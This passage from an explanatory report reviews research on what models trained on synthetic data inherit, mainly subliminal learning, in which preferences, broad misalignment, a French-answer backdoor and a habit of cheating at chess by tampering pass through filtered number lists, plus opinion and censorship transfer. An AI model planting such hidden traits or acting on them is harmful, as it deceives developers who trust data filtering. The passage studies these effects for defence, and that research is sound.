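Self-distilled models did better on a single attempt but gained less from further attempts. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this difference, because a model that guesses a different option each time will eventually be right. A second task, finding paths through a network, avoided this problem and let the researchers count the kinds of route the models used. The self-distilled models used the fewest kinds and failed a test that required the harder routes.

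This happens because the copy prefers answers like the one it has just read. Suppose that one correct method is twice as common as another. If reinforcement learning rewards both equally, its ideal result keeps the ratio at 2 to 1. In self-distillation, the example the copy reads will usually use the common method. If reading it doubles the probability the copy gives to that method and leaves the other unchanged, the ideal result becomes a ratio of 4 to 1.

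Showing the copy more varied correct answers from other models did not solve the problem in the network task. On the science questions, averaging feedback from three copies that were each shown a different correct answer did not help either. All three were copies of the student, so this result is weak evidence about teachers with different training. The self-distilled models also had higher entropy per token on the science questions than the models trained by reinforcement learning, so this common measure is a poor way to detect lost variety.

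### Several teachers, a different loss, or annotations

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to use several models with different training rather than rely on one or two teachers. The arithmetic of the story example supports this if the teachers favour different outputs, but they may not. In the metaphor tests, base models from three developers all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. The evidence from Olmo is also indirect, since nobody varied the number of teachers alone, and Instruct did not end up more varied despite the broader data. Karouzos and colleagues expect that more teachers may only slow the loss, and that a lasting improvement will require changes to the training method.

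Klypa and Cherednichenko propose a loss function for supervised fine-tuning that gives more weight to examples the student predicts poorly and discourages the student from becoming too certain. In their tests, it made several models' answers more varied while keeping answer quality high.

Springer and colleagues go further with annotation-anchored training. During pretraining, they put short tags for features such as topic, location and characters before each passage, so the student learns a broad distribution of tags. The SFT examples have tags too, but these don't count toward the loss, so the student learns to write a good answer for given tags without learning which tags are common in the SFT data. When it receives a prompt, it first generates tags and then an answer that matches them.

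In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of story features such as genre and location was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with annotations. Annotations thus prevented about 85% of the entropy loss seen with ordinary SFT. Average accuracy on standard tests was 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% with ordinary SFT.

Tagging is of little use for patching an existing model, though, because variety stayed close to the level of ordinary SFT when Springer and colleagues added tags only at the SFT stage. The same language model also wrote all the tags and labelled the stories for the entropy measure, so a distinction that it consistently missed would be absent from both the training and the test.

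## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the fault was in the content of the generated data, so someone could in principle have found it by counting men and women, looking at the backgrounds of pictures or comparing the meanings of answers. Subliminal learning is harder to guard against because the content of the data is unrelated to the trait that passes on.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described the effect, and *Nature* published a later version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. Several other groups have since reproduced it, but they disagree about what causes it and about whether the teacher and student must be copies of the same model, which a developer would want to know before choosing a generator.

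### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by telling a model that it loved owls in its system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. In other runs, they fine-tuned the trait into the teacher. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical request, which lists five three-digit numbers and asks for up to ten more and no other text. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything else.

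The student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on the requests and the teacher's numbers but not the prompt about owls. After training, it answered 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary, gives the rates for GPT-4.1. Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The second group are matched controls, so training on lists of numbers cannot by itself explain the difference.

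The trait also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to math problems. Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed hints of the trait. Language models asked to look for the trait could not reliably find it. A model given the data as examples in its prompt, without training on them, did not reliably reveal the trait either. The researchers also read many of the examples and found no hints of it.

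### Misaligned behaviour, skills and backdoors

Cloud and colleagues tested a harmful trait using a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists. In a separate test, they kept only the math solutions with correct answers and reasoning that looked aligned. Students trained on either kind of data gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students trained on solutions from aligned teachers did not.

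*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) extended the experiment to traits that a simple prompt can't produce. In each successful experiment, the teacher and student were copies of the same Qwen model. The three experiments below used three different Qwen models.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a list of words | Answers to 11,000 everyday instructions | 97.6% correct | 44.1% | 26.6% for a control student |
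| Answering in French if a question contains a woman's name | Number sequences | 95.5% in French | 23.5% | 0% for questions with a man's name or no name |
| Cheating at chess by tampering with the game | Number sequences | Nearly every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French behaviour is a backdoor, meaning it appears only when a trigger is present. The student learned both the trigger and the behaviour, although its training data contained no names and no French.

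In the French and chess experiments, the student trained on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, which is more information than a developer gets when buying text. When Dubiński and colleagues trained the student only on the numbers the teacher wrote, the backdoor still transferred, but it took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. The rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training. Text alone therefore seems to transmit complex traits much more weakly.

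### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and trains to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits without training on any digit images or labels.

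Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which also shifts its three extra outputs. To reproduce that shift on thousands of noise images, the student has to change its own hidden layers in a similar way. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the student learns nothing useful from a teacher with different starting weights. The student learns better with more extra outputs, and with noise than with real images. They attribute the advantage of noise to its activating more of the network.

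### Why a shared start draws the student towards the teacher

A short derivation shows why the starting weights matter. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student have in common, and let f(θ) be the list of a model's outputs on all the training inputs. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + D, where D is a small change. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output changes as each weight changes, measured at θ₀. To a first approximation,

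teacher's outputs = f(θ₀) + JD

The student starts at θ₀ and minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. Its outputs initially differ from the teacher's by −JD, so the gradient of the loss is −J′JD, where J′ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. One step of size η against the gradient changes the student's weights by

student's step = η J′JD

The inner product of two changes is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. For this step and D, it is

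D · (η J′JD) = η (JD) · (JD) = η ‖JD‖²

The squared length of JD is never negative. If JD is zero, the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs and the student's weights don't change. Otherwise, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. The inputs affect the result only through J, so they can be numbers, code or noise. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single small step on any data that the teacher generates.

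### What the derivation leaves open about behaviour

A student's weights can move closer to the teacher's while its behaviour moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's. In an invented example, a model has two weights. Its number output is their sum, and its preference for owls is the first weight minus twice the second. The teacher's change D is (0.3, 0.1), which raises its number output by 0.4 and its preference for owls by 0.1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.04, 0.04). This brings its weights closer to the teacher's but lowers its preference for owls by 0.04.

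The student's trait is certain to move in the same direction as the teacher's only under a stronger assumption, that the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on the trait itself. D then points in the direction that raises the trait fastest, so any small step with a positive component along D raises it in the student too. In the example, D could be (0.1, −0.2), which raises the teacher's liking by 0.5. The student's step is then (−0.01, −0.01), which raises its liking by 0.01. The student's liking now changes in the same direction as the teacher's, but the derivation sets no minimum size for the change.

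Real training also takes many steps, and J changes with each one. Kitkana and Arora tested whether the pull persists in the digit network. The direction that improved the match to the extra outputs also improved digit recognition on 78% of steps, but it was almost at right angles to the direction for improving digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak pull was therefore enough to pass on the skill, at least in a network with two hidden layers.

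The derivation does not strictly cover the owl experiment either. A teacher that gets its preference from a prompt has the same weights as the student, so D is zero. Some other mechanism must connect the prompt to a change in weights.

### Which numbers carry the preference

Most of the numbers in a list would be the same whichever animal the teacher preferred. In a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to rare positions, called divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would continue the list differently. For example, two teachers might write the same numbers up to a certain point, where the one that prefers owls would write 318 next and the one that prefers cats would write 642. The student can learn which teacher wrote the list only from these positions.

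An earlier explanation was token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of particular numbers. But Schrodi and colleagues found that students still picked up preferences when trained without the entangled numbers, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

If the signal depends on the order of the numbers, shuffling them should destroy it. Cloud et al. and Schrodi et al. both shuffled numbers across the whole dataset, which preserves how often each number occurs but not the order. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Google's Gemma.

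In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained a different result with smaller models that had no chat training. They took the first number from each of 10,000 lists written by a biased teacher and counted how often each number occurred. They then had the unmodified model write lists, and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The new lists matched the teacher's number frequencies, but each number was independent of the request and of the numbers around it.

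In Pythia-160M and two related models, students trained on these artificial lists showed 40 to 92% of the transfer that the teacher's own lists produced. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, they showed only 5 to 36%. Much of the preference transferred in Pythia therefore comes from how often the teacher writes each number, while in OLMo and the larger chat models more of it seems to depend on order and context. The distinction matters for screening a dataset because number frequencies are easy to check.

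### A preference as a direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues proposed an explanation in June 2026. They argue that the teacher's prompt about loving cats acts much like a steering vector, and that through changes to its weights, the student learns to apply a similar vector to itself. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers that represent the text at each layer, to push the model towards some behaviour.

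The teacher's vector is the average difference between the model's activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. The student's vector is the difference between its activations before and after training. The two vectors grew more similar during training, whereas in control students the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means identical.

Removing the vector from the teacher's activations, with the cat prompt still in place, stopped the teacher's numbers from passing on the preference. Adding the vector without any prompt produced numbers that did pass it on. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the student's acquired preference.

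This account fills the gap in the derivation, because adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as changing a constant term in the model's weights. A prompted teacher therefore behaves as though its weights had changed a little. The account could also explain why filtering fails. A vector that makes a model talk about cats also has side effects peculiar to that model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves the side effects, and a student with the same weights can reproduce them most simply by learning the whole vector.

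There is also considerable evidence that steering vectors don't fully explain how traits pass on. Blank and colleagues found that a preference for rabbits or frogs did not pass on in Qwen2.5-7B, which they attributed to those animals' vectors failing to steer the model. But Feng and colleagues got both preferences to pass on strongly in the same model by adjusting the training settings.

Dubiński and colleagues tested models on predicting a small random network's outputs from four whole numbers, a skill that no prompt could produce. On familiar kinds of input, a steering vector optimised directly for the task explained 39% of the variation, about the same as the 38% explained by a student trained on the teacher's unrelated text. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector explained only 11% while the student explained 29%, so the student had evidently learned more than one vector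 at one layer could express.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. This made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. The noise would presumably have weakened transfer if the trait were carried by the meaning of the data, so the result supports the view that some quirk of the weights carries it.

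### Training settings that strengthen or hide the effect

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they updated all the model's weights instead, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the transfer results from using LoRA.

Feng and colleagues showed in November 2026 that whether a student acquires its teacher's preference depends on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 correction. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect as adding more lists. The researchers suggest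 that a student with many trainable weights and little data memorises the individual lists, and that with more data it becomes simpler to learn the tendency behind them.

In these tests, a high-rank student acquired a preference when training penalised large changes to its weights, but barely picked it up without the penalty. A developer might expect the penalty to block hidden traits, since it keeps the student close to its original weights.

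How researchers question the student also affects what they find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the preference weakens or vanishes if the system prompt differs between training and testing. Feng and colleagues noticed that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice.

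A student model may gain another trait more strongly than its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's liking for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher trait and training conditions, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests only for the trait they know about could therefore underestimate what has passed on.

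### Whether hidden traits cross between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Transfer between different GPT models also generally failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Those two were probably an exception because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model. The *Nature* version of the paper limits its claim to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

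Blank and colleagues studied the question using steering vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Steering a model towards a trait made it better at predicting text it had written when prompted for that trait. The benefit was weaker or absent for the other model's text, and steering made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This fits their view that the side effects are specific to each model. But the comparison did not involve training a student on the other model's numbers, so it is only indirect evidence that transfer between models fails.

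Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on everyday answers from the Qwen teacher that could count letters. Nemotron then counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control. The model could have learned the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that traits passed between models that shared no starting weights, training data or architecture. They used families of small models whose makers had varied one ingredient of pretraining at a time. A teacher model that favoured one animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student model was trained on them. The student's gain was the probability it gave to that animal minus the probability given by a matched control. They trained thousands of students with many different settings and counted how many scored higher than every control.

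| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
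| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. Two models that share these weights but train on different data have drifted far apart by the time one teaches the other, so they don't have a common start in the sense used in the derivation. Sharing the initial weights helped more than sharing the data order in Pythia, but slightly less than sharing the data in OLMo.

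The medians cover only the students that beat every control. Between Pythia and OLMo, 86% of students did not, so a typical student there showed no clear transfer. The effect is still real, because 774 students beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 229. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at modelling ordinary text. In OLMo, there was little such damage.

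The negative results are compatible with these findings. Cloud and colleagues made as few as five runs for some pairs of models and counted the animals that students named, so they could easily have missed a gain of two points. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of answers. The Llama student never named it in 1,000 answers before training and named it in a few percent afterward. Number lists can therefore pass a preference to a model from another family, but the effect is many times weaker than within a family and may require a lot of data.

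Distillation from a teacher's probabilities is less selective about which models a trait can pass between. In a second set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, students wrote their own continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model. But the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" at every position, so the student can learn the preference quite directly. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared.

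Traits also pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues (2026) had a teacher that favoured a country, religion or politician answer everyday instructions, then removed every answer in which a language model detected a subtle trace of the preference. Students from other families still acquired it. Feng and colleagues examined the data for a teacher that favoured Catholicism and found that about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". After they regenerated the data and filtered it with a stronger model, students with a rank-1 correction named Catholicism about half as often. Some of the transfer therefore came from faint hints in the content, which any student can learn from, whatever its weights.

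### Choosing a generator from the student's own family

For hidden traits, the riskiest generator is a version of the student that someone has prompted or fine-tuned to behave differently. An unmodified copy is much safer because it has no extra trait to pass on. In the derivation, D is zero for such a copy, and the control students in these experiments, which trained on an unmodified model's numbers, did not acquire the teacher's preference. Self-generated data can still strengthen a bias the model already shows, as it did with the biographies.

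A developer may modify the generator without thinking of it as a modification. A system prompt that gives the generator a persona to make its examples livelier is the same kind of change as a prompt about owls. The generator may also be an internal model that the developer fine-tuned for some other purpose. Cloud and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to exploit flaws in its reward and then writes reasoning used to train another model. The second model could pick up the habit even if all the reasoning looked sound.

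Product names don't reliably indicate which models started from the same weights. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M have the same maker and the same kind of training but different starting weights, and transfer between them was about as weak as between Pythia and OLMo. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has DeepSeek's name but began as a Qwen model. A developer needs to know whether the generator and student descend from the same checkpoint, but may have no way to find out when buying text from a commercial generator.

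Choosing a generator from another family greatly weakens the transfer of traits through numbers, but the student can still learn what the generator's prose expresses, including political opinions that show in its answers to ordinary tasks. Checking that the generator fails to influence copies of itself doesn't help either. Tang and colleagues compared saved stages of Pythia-160M's pretraining and found that some were better at passing on traits than at acquiring them. Numbers from one of these stages influenced later stages more than they influenced a copy of the stage itself.

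The size of the risk for an ordinary patch is unknown. In most of these experiments, all the training data came from a teacher with one strong, deliberately planted trait. Feng and colleagues found that mixing in answers from a clean model weakened the transfer of a planted preference through prose, and a patch is usually mixed with a lot of other data. But commercial datasets are far larger, and in Feng and colleagues' tests with number lists, more data from the biased teacher strengthened transfer. Until someone measures the risk at that scale, a developer who needs a generator from the student's own family can at least use the unmodified checkpoint, without a persona, and record every prompt and fine-tuning run that shaped the data.

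## Political and religious opinions passed on through answers to ordinary tasks

Many of the traits in the number-list experiments, such as a liking for owls, would hardly matter to a developer. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether a student can pick up its teacher's political or religious leaning from answers to commonsense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. The students came from three model families, and none was a copy of its teacher.

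### Pairs of teachers with opposite leanings

The opinions came from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for the party comparison, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on reworded versions of half the questions (the "covered" questions) and used the other, "uncovered" half only for testing.

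The agreement score measures a model's leaning:

agreement score = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A score of 0.5 means the model's answers match both groups equally. Answers that match neither group don't count. The preference gap is the score of a student whose teacher leaned towards group 1, minus the score of a student whose teacher leaned towards group 2.

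In an invented example, two students each answer 100 questions on party. The student of the Democratic-leaning teacher gives the Democrats' answer 52 times, the Republicans' answer 45 times and some other answer 3 times. The score leaves out the other answers, so it is 52/97, or 0.536. The student of the Republican-leaning teacher gives each group's answer 49 times and scores 0.5. The preference gap is 0.036, or 3.6 points.

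The real teachers leaned much further. In the party pairs, one teacher scored between 0.70 and 0.77 and the other between 0.22 and 0.26. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three task sets. In WinoGrande, it answered "1" or "2" to choose which of two nouns fills a blank. In MMLU, it answered with a letter from A to D, and in GSM8K it wrote out a solution. The students trained only on these answers, none of which were to survey questions.

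### How much the students acquired

| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (teachers) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B (students) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (students) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B (students) | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was small but positive for every student model, task set, pair of groups and method of training the teachers. The students acquired 2 to 9% of their teachers' gap on the covered questions and 3 to 13% on the uncovered ones. Transfer was weakest to Qwen and strongest from the teachers trained on religious opinions.

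The test has 100 questions, so changing one answer from one group's to the other's moves the score by about a point, and Qwen's gaps amount to one or two answers. When Liu and colleagues retrained their opinion models with different random seeds, the scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points, so a single pair of students could easily differ this much by chance. Each student figure in the table averages 45 pairs, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but many of those pairs share teachers and test questions, so they are not independent.

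The teachers were also extreme by design. A generator with a milder leaning would presumably pass on less of it, which could make a 1-point gap impossible to detect.

### An opinion or a habit of choosing certain options

The OLMo student picked up at least as much of the leaning as the Llama student did, even though its teacher was a Llama model. Hidden signals that depend on shared weights usually transfer poorly between model families, so something visible in the answers may have carried part of the leaning.

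One possible explanation is a preference for certain option numbers. The correct WinoGrande answer was "1" for 51% of the questions, but individual teachers chose "1" from 13% to 95% of the time. In one pair of teachers with opposite leanings on religion, the rates differed by 65 percentage points. The evangelical answer had the higher option number on 67% of the covered religion questions. A student with no religious opinion would therefore score 0.67 if it always chose the higher-numbered of the two groups' answers and 0.33 if it always chose the lower-numbered one, a gap of 34 points.

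Liu and colleagues reply that the gap was also positive for MMLU, where the teachers chose the letters about equally often, and for GSM8K, where the students learned written solutions. Option numbers therefore can't explain everything. But when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options in their opinion test, the leanings of the opinion-trained models mostly reversed too. Those models had apparently learned option numbers more than opinions. Running the same test on the students would help to show what they had acquired, but Liu and colleagues report it only for the opinion-trained models.

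The teachers were also often wrong, answering only 54% of WinoGrande questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% of GSM8K problems. Two teachers who both answer a multiple-choice question correctly give the same label, so their students can differ only because of questions that at least one teacher got wrong. If a developer who knew the correct answers discarded the wrong labels, the two multiple-choice datasets would differ only in which questions remained. Correct GSM8K solutions could still differ in wording.

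### What the teacher determines and what the data determine

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the teacher wrote the answers that the students imitated, so the effects of the teacher and the data are hard to separate. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects for misaligned behaviour in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice, and used it to teach a copy of the original model on harmless prompts.

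In one method, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each token. The student became misaligned even though it never trained on text from the teacher. Misalignment transferred more strongly than with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and about as strongly as when the student was trained to match the teacher's full token probabilities on those answers.

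Askin and colleagues then kept the teacher fixed and changed the data, for example by using mathematics problems as prompts or having a different model write the responses. The data changed how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and kinds of request the misalignment affected most. An aligned teacher could also realign a misaligned student.

If opinions behave in the same way, a developer can limit the transfer by choosing prompts carefully, but has to examine the teacher to know which opinion might transfer. It is uncertain whether they do, because the student models in Askin and colleagues' study started from the same weights as their teachers, while those in Liu and colleagues' study did not.

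### Small skews in the data, larger skews in the model

Patching a model directly with opinionated text carries a larger risk. When Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on party questions with 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement score on the covered questions was 0.72. When 80% of answers came from college graduates, its agreement score on the education questions was 0.97.

They compared SFT alone with four longer training sequences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is preference training without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is reinforcement learning in which a model answers a question several times and training favours the answers that score above average. The table shows the amplification in points, averaged over three models and the three pairs of groups. A negative figure means the model was closer to an even split than its data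 was.

| Training | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The opinions also spread, in a weaker form, to questions the training data did not cover. On covered questions, Qwen3-8B was the one exception to the average pattern. On education, it ended up closer to an even split than its training data after SFT, GRPO and DPO.

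Part of the amplification comes from recording only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 1, not 0.6. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification was smaller for every training sequence but did not disappear. Having the models reason before answering largely prevents amplification, but it still left them about as skewed as their data.

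Adding other data did little to reduce the amplification, which persisted even when the training set contained five times as many MMLU questions as opinion questions. As with the surgeons' biographies, the proportions among the relevant examples matter more than their share of the whole dataset.

### Removing an opinion

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove party leanings. They started with 33 models, eleven from each of three base models, whose leanings ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT could bring all of them to an even score, using data with 40 to 60% Democratic answers. Balanced DPO data left the models close to where they had started. Balancing a strongly Republican model with DPO required data in which the Democratic answer was the preferred one in a clear majority of pairs. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, no final mixture could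 balance 17 of the 33 models.

The training objectives explain the difference between SFT and DPO. Let r be the odds that the model gives the Democratic answer over the Republican one, and let p be the share of examples that favour the Democratic answer. If training reaches its ideal result,

after SFT: new r = p / (1 − p)

after DPO: new r = old r × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β controls how far DPO may move the model. The old odds have no effect on the result of SFT. With balanced data, p / (1 − p) equals 1, so DPO leaves the odds unchanged. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. A model that gave the Democratic answer 1% of the time would, in theory, still give it 1% of the time after balanced DPO, about 37% with p = 0.6, and 98% with p = 0.7. Real training stops short of the ideal, but the formula shows why DPO requires the developer to know how strong the existing leaning is.

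SFT on balanced answers is therefore the safer repair for an imported opinion. The developer still has to know which opinion to look for, and standard tests of social bias may not reveal it. Scores on three of these tests (BBQ, DiscrimEval and CrowS-Pairs) did not consistently change with the models' opinions. Liu and colleagues also measured the repairs only on covered questions, and they repaired models with planted opinions rather than students that had acquired a leaning from task answers.

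A repaired model may also revert more easily. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 40 examples that opposed their current leaning. Among the Qwen models, 55% of the relevant answers switched sides when earlier training had changed the model's original leaning, compared with 20% when it had not.

### Common training data and expressed values

These experiments used datasets built to contain opposing opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead studied datasets that developers commonly use for general training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

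Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) quickly changed the models' answers. The researchers compared Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, with WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. In the examples related to the test topics, 67% of Alpaca's answers were supportive and 72% of WildChat's were neutral, and the models trained on each dataset shifted in the same direction as its answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Because the datasets contain different questions, the generators may not be responsible for the whole difference.

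Preference training came next, using UltraFeedback, which relies on AI judgements, and HH-RLHF, which relies on human ones. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this training changed the models' values little or not at all, which fits many of their results but not all. With UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose by 20 points under one training method and 27 under another, but by only 1 point under DPO.

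Bhatia and colleagues argue that the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, and a method called SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, which penalises movement away from the starting model, left it unchanged.

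Synthetic preference data can pass on an opinion strongly when the two answers in a pair disagree about it. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results, since their DPO pairs always set one group's answer against the other's. In many ordinary pairs, both answers share the same position, so the rejected answer cancels it out. An SFT patch has no rejected answer, so the student learns the position directly.

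### Refusals in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Political censorship can be tested using a teacher model that nobody modified for an experiment. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that Chinese models refused political questions much more often than models from elsewhere. In Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows*, CTGT, which sells distilled models, said that financial firms worry about inheriting such censorship, for example in how a model describes risk in the Chinese property market.

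Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 usually answered with a stock statement favourable to China and occasionally refused. The researchers then gave the same prompts to six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from R1. These models censored only 0.15 to 0.30% of the prompts. Very little of R1's censorship therefore transferred to these distilled models, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the work as evidence that it does transfer.

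Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reached a different result for one of the six, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It refused a range of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that an ordinary Llama model of the same size answered. They searched for refused topics instead of using a fixed list of prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. Refusals can also depend on the numerical precision at which a model runs. A related model that Perplexity had trained to remove the censorship refused ten groups of sensitive topics when compressed to 8-bit numbers, but none at full precision. Rager and colleagues caution that their method cannot identify where a refusal came from.

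Naseh and colleagues also added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined data. With 10 such answers, the fine-tuned model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 the rate was 95.5%. Replacing the 10 answers with a fixed refusal raised the rate from 82% to 98.5%. Censorship also spread to other Chinese topics.

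The low rates in DeepSeek's own students therefore don't mean that censorship is hard to pass on. According to Rager and colleagues, R1's fine-tuning tasks were largely logic, reasoning and coding, which would rarely prompt a censored answer. Naseh and colleagues tested for censorship, not opinion, so they could have missed a shift of a few points like the one Liu and colleagues measured. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the planted censorship either. With 30 censored answers in the data, the student scored 81% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 85% without them, and its score on difficult science questions rose from 42% to 43%.

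## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

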